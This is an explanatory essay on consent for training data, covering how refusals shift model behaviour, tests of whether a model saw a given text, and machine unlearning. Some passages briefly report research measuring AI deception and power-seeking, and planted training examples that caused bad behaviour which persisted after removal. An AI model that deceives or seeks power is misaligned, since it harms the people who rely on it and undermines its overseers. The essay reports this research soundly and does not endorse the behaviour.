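The model trained partly on 4chan text was at first more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but it was much less toxic after preference training. The second test showed the same pattern, with final scores of 29.7 for the clean-text model and 13.0 for the mixed-text model. The benefit began to shrink once 4chan made up more than about 10% to 15% of the training text.

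Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples doesn't form a separate concept of toxicity. Its internal signals for toxic language overlap with those for unrelated things, so developers can't suppress one without disturbing the others. In support, the researchers found that a simple classifier could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal signals of a model trained on 4chan data than from those of a model trained without it.

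The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, which may have helped a little. The benefit also depends on the later correction. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that adding a small share of unsafe examples to otherwise harmless training data made models behave less safely. On one test, a model with eight billion weights went from giving unsafe answers 62% of the time to 86%. Li and colleagues' models were also worse before correction, so the two results are compatible.

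This means that refusals of consent may have drawbacks even when they remove unpleasant text. If a forum refuses to let its posts be used for training, the data loses both the insults and the replies that object to them. A model trained on neither might be more polite at first but harder to correct later.

### Does post-training wash out the effect?

These results bear on two rival predictions about what happens when people refuse to let their text be used for training. The first is that a model shifts towards the views and conduct in the remaining text, and keeps some of that shift after it is trained to be a chatbot. The second is that post-training removes the shift, so models that differ after pretraining end up much alike.

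The second prediction has a reasonable basis. Developers choose post-training data to shape behaviour, and they use it last. Longpre and colleagues found that order matters when they studied text from different years. If the later, task-specific training data was a year out of step with the test, scores fell by an average of 2.8 points, while a year's mismatch in the pretraining text cost only 0.4 points. But that smaller loss remained even when the later training used up-to-date examples, so the washing out was incomplete. (These tests measured how well models handled news, tweets and scientific papers, not their values.)

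The evidence on behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that post-training completely erases the effects of pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the unfiltered model and the one with good examples received identical post-training but still scored 25 points apart on a test of deception and power-seeking. The safety examples in that post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous instructions, and didn't target the behaviours in the test. A developer who trained directly against those behaviours might close much of the gap.

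The simple version of the first prediction also fails. The model pretrained on bad examples about AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but did better than the unfiltered model afterwards. The models pretrained on 4chan data likewise went from worse than the clean model to better. In both cases the pretraining text still affected the final model, but in the opposite direction from its effect before post-training. A developer who tests a model only before post-training could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how a refusal of consent affects the final model.

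The political data doesn't show which prediction is correct, because OLMo 3's pretraining and post-training datasets lean the same way. The second prediction also assumes that refusals leave the post-training data unchanged, but post-training could add its own skew if the chatbot users who allow training have different values from those who opt out. Developers can depend less on these users by having an AI model rate the answers, as Xu and colleagues did for Apertus 1.5, but they then have to rely on that model's values.

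Pretraining text probably has a lasting effect on model behaviour, but the effect of ordinary opt-outs may be small. The subject filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed 9.3% of the text, taking nearly everything on one topic, and changed one kind of behaviour by 14 points. Fan and colleagues' opt-out filter removed a similar share, 8%, but took a little from many topics. Opt-in rules could have a much larger effect because they can remove most modern conversation at once.

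### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the two predictions directly with corpora that differ only in what they leave out. They would start with an open corpus of 500 billion tokens that records the web address of every document. If real refusals covered 8% of it, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, they would compare four versions of the corpus.

| Corpus | Tokens removed | What the researchers remove |
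|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Nothing |
| Refusals honoured | 40 billion | Every site that refuses |
| Random removal | 40 billion | Sites chosen at random, whether or not they refuse |
| Removal matched by topic | 40 billion | Sites that do not refuse, with the same mix of topics as those that do |

A difference in behaviour between models trained on the full corpus and those trained after random removal would show the effect of having less text. A difference between random removal and removal of the refusing sites would show that those sites' text is unusual in some way. If topic-matched removal produced the same behaviour as removing the refusing sites, the cause would be the loss of certain subjects. Otherwise, refusing sites would differ from other sites that write about the same subjects.

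All the models should be trained on the same number of tokens, which means repeating a little text in the reduced corpora. It would also be worth training more than one model design on each corpus. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), a study of bias in medical models, is a precedent for both. It cut two general corpora to 89 billion tokens, the size of its own dataset, then trained three kinds of model on each of the three datasets.

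Comparing corpora requires several training runs on each. Suppose the misalignment rates of models trained on the same corpus have a standard deviation of two percentage points. With one model per corpus, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. With five models per corpus, the standard error falls to 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference.

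The researchers should fix the tests before they train anything and run them before and after post-training. The tests should cover:

- misalignment, with questions that no training document was written to match
- honesty, including whether a model admits that it doesn't know
- stereotypes, and both the production and the recognition of toxic text
- positions on political issues
- advice to people in difficult situations, such as the sister on the carers' forum

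The experiment needs two versions of post-training. In the first, every model would receive the same conversations and ratings. The second would use only ratings from people who agree to let a company train on them. Researchers can't use the chats of users who have opted out, but they could pay a varied group of people who consent to the experiment to rate answers, and ask each of them separately whether a company could train on the same ratings. The control for the second version would use the ratings left after removing an equal number at random.

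If the refusal models differed from the random-removal models both before and after post-training, that would strongly support the first prediction. If the difference disappeared after the shared post-training, that would strongly support the second. If the difference reversed, the result would resemble that of Li and colleagues. If no difference appeared at any stage, refusals on today's scale would probably have little effect on the values of models of that size.

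Training 20 models would take about 400,000 chip-hours at the compute use reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. Li and colleagues trained each of their smaller models in under 12 hours on 16 chips, so a pilot with 20 models of that size would need fewer than 4,000 chip-hours. The least compute-intensive first step would be to run value tests on the models that Fan and colleagues have already trained. Any large difference between those models could show which behaviours deserve a proper test.

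## Tests of whether a model was trained on given data

People who refuse consent can enforce the refusal only if they can show that a developer ignored it. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so an outsider has to look for traces of it in the model. The model may reproduce the owner's text. It may predict the text better than a model that never saw it, which membership inference tests for. Or it may react to a unique marker that the owner planted in the text before publishing it.

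### Reproduced text

A model that continues a long passage word for word has probably memorised it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection included in the Pile. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, repeating this throughout the book. A book's coverage is the share of its text that lies in passages whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

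Even a 1% threshold is hard to meet. A model that assigned each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). The table shows coverage at the 1% threshold.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Developers trained all three models on Books3, which contains both books. Reproduced text can therefore show that a model learned from a book, but a failure to reproduce text doesn't rule it out.

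Most of the 200 books gave results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, although it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it could generate almost the entire book. Models of similar size also differed widely. At a threshold of 0.1%, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Popularity seems to matter, since people quote and copy famous books widely online. A post that appears once on a carers' forum is much less likely to be extractable from a model.

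Copies also make it hard to tell where a model learned a passage. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not learn from whole copyrighted books, still reproduced parts of one book in the test. Those parts were quotations that appear all over the web, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. This is a serious problem for someone enforcing a refusal, because if a model reproduces the sister's post, its developer may have ignored the forum's robots.txt or found a copy on another site.

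Tests that look for exact matches miss some copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but at least an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five tokens changed.

Short matches have the opposite problem, because a model may have guessed the next few words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly continued 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data for ten tokens, compared with about 1.84% of passages from entries dated after that data ended. Roughly a quarter of the apparent copying could therefore be correct guesses. Over 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better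 evidence that the model was trained on the text.

They applied the same idea to books by pairing each one with a later book by the same author. For *The Hunger Games* they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out too late for Llama 3.1 to have learned from it. They first removed the newer book's quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A passage from the older book counted as memorised if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage left in the newer one. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

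Much of this memorised text would in practice never appear in an answer. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages counted as memorised would take longer than the age of the universe to produce, even at a thousand attempts per second.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a text by using the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. The model doesn't have to reproduce anything. Training on a text lowers the loss, but a low loss alone is poor evidence because some text is easy for any model to predict. A tester therefore compares the loss with that of a reference model that was not trained on the text.

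Suppose the sister's post has a loss of 2.1 on the suspect model and 2.4 on the reference, while a standard cookie notice has losses of 0.80 and 0.81. The post is more likely than the notice to have been in the training data because its gap between the two models is larger (0.3 versus 0.01), even though its loss is higher. The tester chooses a threshold and flags every text whose gap exceeds it. The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that the test flags.

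Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the strongest version of this test at the largest scale so far. They trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights, each on a random half of a pool of web documents. They could then compare models trained on any given document with models that were not.

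The test's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, but reached 0.8 for a model that had seen its data ten times.

The most confident results were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 documents that the test flagged most strongly for one model, 287 were not in its training data. Guessing would have produced about 500 errors, since half the pool was training data. The researchers also could not support the 713 correct results by getting the model to reproduce text from those documents. Even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts to reproduce.

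### Why a low error rate is not enough

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, covering 50 billion tokens, and inserted 7,814 documents, each chosen at random from a pair of similar documents. The published OLMo 2 model was trained on the same text in the same order, apart from these insertions, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

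Among pairs of new documents that the model saw once, the inserted document gained more than its partner 85.4% of the time, which shows that training leaves a trace. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

To see what those rates mean in practice, suppose an organisation tests ten million posts and 0.2% of them were in the training data.

| Posts | Number | Rate flagged | Flagged |
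|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 20,000 | 3.8% | 760 |
| Not in the training data | 9,980,000 | 1% | 99,800 |

More than 99 in 100 accusations would be false. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this test detects 0.19% of training documents, so it would correctly flag 38 posts and wrongly flag 9,980. If half the posts had been in the training data, the original threshold would give 190,000 correct accusations and 50,000 false ones. The organisation can't tell which case applies, because the developer keeps secret what share of the posts it trained on.

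Forum posts are easier to detect than most text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, they detected 52% of the training posts at the same false positive rate. In the example, that would give 10,400 correct accusations, fewer than one in ten of all accusations. The test would also require a reference model that no outsider has.

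Repetition also makes training data easier to detect. The share of research papers detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight, though the researchers had only about 100 pairs at each exposure level above one. Groups of documents are far easier to detect than single ones. With 13 pairs, each with a suspect document and a similar one the model hadn't seen, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had learned from the suspect group. The carers' forum might therefore be able to make a case about its whole archive even when the sister can't make one about her post. Training the model to be a chatbot would leave most of the evidence, since 89% of the average effect survived post-training.

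### The need for a valid control

These results depend on comparing suspect documents with unused documents of the same kind. Banaei and colleagues tested groups of 13 research papers that the model had not been trained on, using unused Stack Exchange posts for comparison. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because training on many other papers had made the model better at predicting papers in general.

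Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this difficulty rules out membership inference as proof against commercial models. An accuser has to show that the model would have behaved differently without the disputed text. The only direct way to show this is to retrain the model without that text, but an outsider can't do this and has to use a substitute.

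Each substitute has its own weakness. A newspaper could compare its old articles with ones published after the model's training data ended, but the newer articles describe newer events. An author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but other websites write about the published version. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen at random between naming her hero Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained only on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia, and not on the book, would assign a much higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version.

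A developer could also deliberately weaken the evidence by training on reworded versions of the text. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the tests worked much less well on models trained this way.

Zhang and colleagues set a convincing standard for proof, but a weaker standard might be enough to justify an investigation. A carefully matched test of a large archive could give a regulator reason to ask for a developer's records.

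### Planted markers

An owner can create a valid control in advance by choosing a marker at random. Suppose the forum's owner generates 10,000 random strings, picks one by lottery and hides it in the code of the forum's pages. Later, the owner measures a new model's loss on all 10,000. If the model was not trained on the pages, its losses don't depend on which string was published, so the chance that the published string is among the 100 with the lowest loss is at most 100 / 10,000, or 1%. More generally, if the owner chooses from N strings and counts a rank in the top k as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most k / N.

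This holds even if the tester knows nothing about the developer's data or methods, provided the string doesn't influence other text on the web. A meaningless string that only crawlers are likely to read should meet that condition. But markers can't reveal training on copies of pages that developers collected before the markers were added, and someone may copy a marked page, including its marker, to a site that allows crawling.

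Markers must also leave a trace strong enough to detect. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented sequences into books in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Short and medium-length sequences were undetectable even when repeated 100 times in a book. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.75, but they add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. A publisher could spread that many copies across a large website, but the sister could hardly fit them in a forum post.

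Developers routinely delete duplicate text, so they can easily remove copies of a repeated marker by accident. Many of their programs look for identical runs of 50 or more tokens. If only one copy survives, the trace may be too weak to find. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) therefore varied the copies slightly. With ten identical copies of a 100-token marker, the AUC was 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered it only to 0.87, while a single copy gave 0.59. The researchers added the markers in a short extra round of training on 100 books, so the traces might be weaker after full pretraining. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that should remain detectable even if a developer paraphrases the text.

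### How the Goldfish loss hides evidence

Developers can also train a model so that it copies less. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation used to adjust the weights. The model still receives those tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. A fixed rule skips the same tokens each time a passage appears. If the skipped tokens changed, the model could learn the missing ones from repeated copies.

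Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of producing each token it has learned and a 50% chance of guessing each token that training skipped. With ordinary training, it would reproduce a 500-token passage with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. If training skipped one token in 50, the passage would contain ten gaps and the probability would fall to 0.999^490 × 0.5^10, or about 0.06%. A 50-token passage would have only one gap, and its probability would fall from 95% to 48%. Skipping so few tokens therefore protects long passages much better than short ones.

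*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the Goldfish loss, set to skip 2% of tokens, on models with one to eight billion weights. It scored how closely each model's continuation matched the original text, with 1 meaning a full match. After 128 exposures to a text, the largest model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most passages. Models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as the others on general tests.

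Less copying benefits the people in the text, but it doesn't make the use consensual. The developer has still trained on the sister's post, and the model may still have learned her brother's name and diagnosis. Removing refused sites also reduced copying slightly in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, but by leaving the text out.

The Goldfish loss also makes reproduced text, the most persuasive kind of evidence, harder to obtain. The Apertus team combined this loss with a filter that honoured refusals, but a developer that ignored refusals could use the loss too. An outsider who looked for copied passages might then find equally few in both models. Membership inference might still work, since the model learns from the tokens that the loss doesn't skip, but it is much weaker evidence about a single post.

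### What developers have to disclose

A developer's own records can show whether a model was trained on given data, which these tests can only estimate. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, as Ertan and colleagues point out, and considered no technical tests of the model.

The EU's training-data summary makes some of this information public without a lawsuit, but in far less detail. Developers must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content, though the requirement is lower for small companies. Developers don't have to list individual pages, and the summaries the AI Accountability Lab assessed didn't even name websites.

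The summary mostly narrows the possibilities for an individual. Since Anthropic lists Common Crawl as a source, the sister could check whether that archive holds her thread, but she couldn't learn whether Anthropic's filters kept it. If a developer named the forum, she would know that the developer's crawler had visited it, but not whether it had taken her post. A copy on somebody's blog would be listed under the blog's address, if at all. The summary would help her brother even less, because it lists sources and he may not know which ones mention him.

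Searching an open corpus gives a much clearer answer. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched more than eight terabytes of OLMo 2's published training data for any run of at least 40 words that matched their documents. The sister could do the same with her post if she had the technical skill. But publishing a corpus would also let anyone read about her brother's illness. A developer could instead keep the corpus private and offer a lookup tool like the one BigCode built for programmers. The sister could then check whether her post had been used, though she would have to trust the developer to search all of its data.

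## Experiments on removing data from a trained model

If a lookup tool showed the sister that a developer had trained on her post, she could ask the developer to remove the post's influence from the finished model. Machine unlearning aims to do this by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used.

### Removal and suppression

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define exact removal by comparison with retraining. Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset D and now wants to remove a part of it, F. A removal method is exact if

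distribution of models after training on D and removing F = distribution of models after training only on D without F

The definition compares distributions because chance affects the weights in every training run. If the two distributions are identical, nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer removed F after training or never used it.

Approximate removal allows a small difference from retraining without the removed data. In a common version, the probability of any outcome under either procedure must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome that occurs 10% of the time after retraining can occur at most about 11% of the time after approximate removal.

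Suppression only changes what a model outputs. A developer could train the model to decline questions about the brother, or filter his name out of its answers, while the weights still contained what it had learned from the post.

Exact removal doesn't guarantee that the information will stop appearing in a model's output either. If a blog had copied the post and the developer removed only the original, the retrained model might still give the brother's diagnosis. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training pictures included people's own photographs of him.

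### Why a post has no place of its own in the weights

Each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a post also affects what the model learns from later texts. For example, a toy model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each text moves it halfway towards that text's target value. The sister's post has a target of 1, so it moves the weight to 0.5. The next text has a target of 3 and moves the weight to 1.75.

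Without the post, the second text would have moved the weight from 0 to 1.5. The post's lasting effect is therefore 0.25, although it originally added 0.5. A developer who subtracted the original 0.5 would get 1.25 instead of the correct 1.5. In a real model, billions of weights go through a long series of updates that depend on earlier ones in the same way.

### Retraining from scratch

Retraining without the post is the simplest exact method, but it takes a lot of computing even for a fairly small model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used about 37,000 chip-hours (512 high-end chips for three days) to train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. A developer who collected requests and retrained such a model every 45 days would use about 300,000 chip-hours a year.

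The new model also has to start from random weights and not from the old ones, as Apertus 1.5 did.

Perfect retraining can harm people who didn't ask for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) constructs an attack in which someone who controls a few entries in a dataset requests their deletion and studies how the published result changes. For some calculations, this reveals almost the entire dataset, even though the same calculations would have been secure without deletions. This is a mathematical result about particular tasks and doesn't show that the attack works on chatbots.

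### Sharded training

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), an exact method that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers by voting. Deleting an item then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

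The developer also divides each shard into slices, trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice. After deleting an item, the developer can restart training from the weights saved just before that item's slice was added.

Suppose a developer splits a million posts into 20 shards of 50,000, and each shard into 50 slices of 1,000. If each training stage adds one slice and reads every post included so far once, one shard requires 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 readings, and all 20 require 25.5 million. The number of readings needed to delete one post depends on which slice contains it.

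| Position of the deleted post | Readings needed | Saving over full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First slice | 1,275,000 | 20 times |
| Average over all slices | 858,500 | About 30 times |
| Last slice | 50,000 | 510 times |

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 20 people withdraw at once and each person's posts are in one randomly chosen shard, the developer has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models (20 × (1 − 0.95^20)). Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is below about three times the number of shards.

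"Machine Unlearning" reports tests of SISA on classification models, using 20 shards with 50 slices each. For shopping records, SISA handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything from that earlier data.

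The ImageNet result suggests that splitting the training data could also harm the performance of language models, which need a lot of varied data too. If a developer divided the text among 20 language models, each would learn from a twentieth of it, and the developer would have to run all 20 to produce an answer. Bogen and colleagues add that developers can't apply such methods to models they have already trained in the ordinary way.

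### Replaying the training run

A developer can also keep a detailed log of training and then repeat part of the training without the deleted items. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment, and saved the weights at intervals. To delete an example, the system returns to the last save before the example first appeared. It then replays the remaining steps, replacing the example with a blank that has no effect on the weights.

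The method was exact in every test. After a random 5% of the examples were deleted, all 2,775,208,960 values in the largest model matched those from a separate run with gaps where those examples had been. Removing 400 of 4,000 examples from a model with about 1.5 billion values also gave a perfect match. This standard of exactness is narrower than the usual definition, because it means reproducing one particular run with gaps in it. The two runs also shared much of their code, so the same bug could have affected both.

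Replay saved almost no time. For the largest model, it took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. If m deleted items lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the developer can expect to replay about m / (m + 1) of the run, even with perfectly placed checkpoints. This is half the run for one item, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. The developer replays less if all the deleted items fall late in training, as in one test that required replaying only 41% of the steps.

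The experiments used one chip at a time and covered only extra training of models that other developers had already pretrained. Replay can't remove data from that pretraining because nobody kept the necessary log. It is therefore most promising for a short final stage of training on data from identifiable people, such as chats or ratings.

### Approximate removal by further training

Most researchers who work on language models try to remove data by training the finished model a little more. In *SoK*, a 2025 review of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace many of these methods to gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. If this goes on too long, the model loses its general ability, so developers usually train it on text they want to keep at the same time:

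total loss = forgetting loss + λ × loss on the kept text

A larger λ protects the model's other abilities more strongly. A later method, negative preference optimisation, also weakens the push away from the unwanted text as that text becomes less likely. When the method's main setting, β, is 1, the push falls to about 18% of its original strength once the model is a tenth as likely to produce a passage as before.

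Researchers often test these methods with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have read about them elsewhere. Researchers train a model on all the authors, try to remove some, and compare the result with a model trained only on the others. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' answers about the removed authors. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the two models' answers differ.

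*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reproduces earlier results for the removal of 1% of the data, or 40 questions.

| Method | Forget quality | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.003 | 0 |
| Retraining without the removed authors | 1.000 | −0.013 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.007 | −0.023 |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept data | 0.014 | −0.020 |
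| Training to prefer "I don't know" | 0.097 | −0.002 |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 0.007 | −0.063 |

All the approximate methods leave a model that differs detectably from one retrained without the data, although the test has little statistical power because it uses only 40 questions. The best of these methods trains the model to say that it doesn't know, which suppresses the information without removing it.

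A newer method called UNLEARN did better in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which compares seven methods on three models. It was the only one to reach a forget quality above 0.1 on all three and keep general ability close to the original. The figures come from UNLEARN's creators and cover only questions in English.

MUSE, another common benchmark, uses membership inference to compare the changed model with one retrained without the removed data, but on its tests of copied text and factual knowledge, lower scores count as better. Yoon and colleagues object that a retrained model may still answer some questions correctly because it learned the answers from other sources, so a moderate score can be closer to true removal than a score of zero.

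Tests that ask about a person in only one way can also miss information that remains in the model. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images. After removal, a model might fail to give a person's attribute but still name the person when given the attribute. Similarly, a model could refuse to reveal the diagnosis of a forum member's brother but still answer a question about which member's brother stopped taking lithium. Attributes that many people share also survived more often than unique ones, because the remaining data kept reinforcing them.

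### Knowledge that comes back

If a model has really lost some knowledge, a little training on other material shouldn't restore it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing. They then trained it on just five examples from the data it was supposed to keep, and its score rose to 62.4%. The attempted removal had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

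Yoon and colleagues list gentler ways to recover supposedly removed content, including rephrasing the question, asking it in another language, and storing the model's weights at lower precision, which developers routinely do to save memory.

Feng and colleagues argue that current tests can make removal look more or less successful than it was. They took a model that had never seen TOFU and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the dataset's invented authors. The model then did better on questions about different invented authors. It couldn't have recovered knowledge it never had, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. A test that retrains a model can therefore teach it to answer correctly.

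Prompts used to test whether a model retains removed knowledge can themselves supply the answers. Some researchers run automated searches for a 100-token string that makes a model reveal such knowledge. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of this length can hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode the answers that one attack obtained. When they optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test and gave it to a model that hadn't, the second model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

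Developers can distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same light training to a model retrained without the data. If only the supposedly cleaned model regains the knowledge, it still contained that knowledge before the light training. The jump after five examples is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but it isn't conclusive without this control.

### Removing what the data taught

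A person's data can also affect a model's skills and behaviour, and questions about the data don't test for this. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model on another company's worked solutions to maths problems without permission. If the developer later makes the model refuse those problems, the model may pass a removal test and still be better at maths than it would have been without the solutions.

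Removing training data can affect a model's alignment. Suppose a carers' forum withdraws its posts, and the kind replies in them had made a model gentler with frightened people. Exact removal would undo that improvement, unless other text would have taught the model the same thing. If a method that needed less computation made the model forget only the members' stories, the model would still benefit from data whose owners had withdrawn permission.

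Experiments with harmful training data suggest that learned behaviour is hard to remove. In tests cited by Yoon and colleagues, researchers planted examples that caused bad behaviour, then used removal methods to delete exactly those examples, but the behaviour often remained.

### Whether unlearning meets legal demands

Bogen and colleagues argue that lawmakers and companies expect too much of unlearning. They first object that it is hard to decide what to delete. A man could ask a developer to remove everything about him, but the developer would have to find posts that call him "my brother" and decide whether to delete the replies as well. A narrow search would miss some of this information, but widening it would remove other people's words.

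Deleting every relevant post would not stop a model from inferring the brother's diagnosis. If a user described his age, symptoms and family, the model might guess correctly from what it had learned about similar people. Suppression could block some of those answers, but a filter has to store the brother's name to recognise it. No method can control what people do with the answers they get.

Companies could argue that preventing disclosure is enough, since people are mainly harmed when a model reveals something. Yoon and colleagues accept this when disclosure is the only concern, but want developers to call it suppression rather than removal. Companies could also object that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request. Yoon and colleagues hold that the cost doesn't change what removal means, and that a developer that can't afford to retrain should say what it has done instead.

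*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate names for two goals. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, which is normally the goal of a privacy request. "Unlearning" removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from examples not listed for removal. For instance, a model can fully untrain one person's post about lithium and still retain a lot of information about lithium from other examples.

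Bogen and colleagues concede that if a person's complaint is that a developer used their data without permission, removing that data may be a complete remedy, even if the model can still make inferences about them from properly obtained data. The sister may want only this, but her brother also needs suppression because he objects to people learning about his illness from any source. The law is not yet clear on which remedy a deletion request requires when the data has shaped a model's weights.

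### Models built for withdrawal

A developer can make data easier to remove by keeping each contributor's influence in a separate part of the model. FlexOlmo begins with a model trained on public data. Each data owner copies part of it and trains the copy on their own data, while the public model stays frozen. The trained copy becomes a module that works alongside the public model and the other owners' modules, and a router selects which modules to use for each token. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes their module and its entry in the router.

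Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, Reddit posts, computer code and maths.

| Test | Public model only | With all seven modules |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Computer code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Academic and professional subjects (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |

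If every owner withdrew their data, the model's scores would fall to those of the public model, shown in the first column. Part of the full model's gain over the public model may come from its size, since it has 37 billion weights and the public model has 7 billion. When Shi and colleagues removed only the news module, the model became worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed.

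They also measured how keeping the data apart affected performance, using a smaller version with three added modules. This version scored 47.8, while a similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

Removing a module removes all influence of the data it was trained on, with one possible exception. Shi and colleagues offer an optional step that adjusts the whole router using public documents similar to each owner's data. A program trained on the owner's data selects those documents, so the data could still slightly influence the shared router after the owner withdraws. Skipping the step lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

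The design gives control to whoever owns a dataset, so the brother would still have to persuade the carers' forum to act. The forum could withdraw its whole module immediately, but if only his sister withdrew, it would have to retrain the module without her post. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, each module used 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed.

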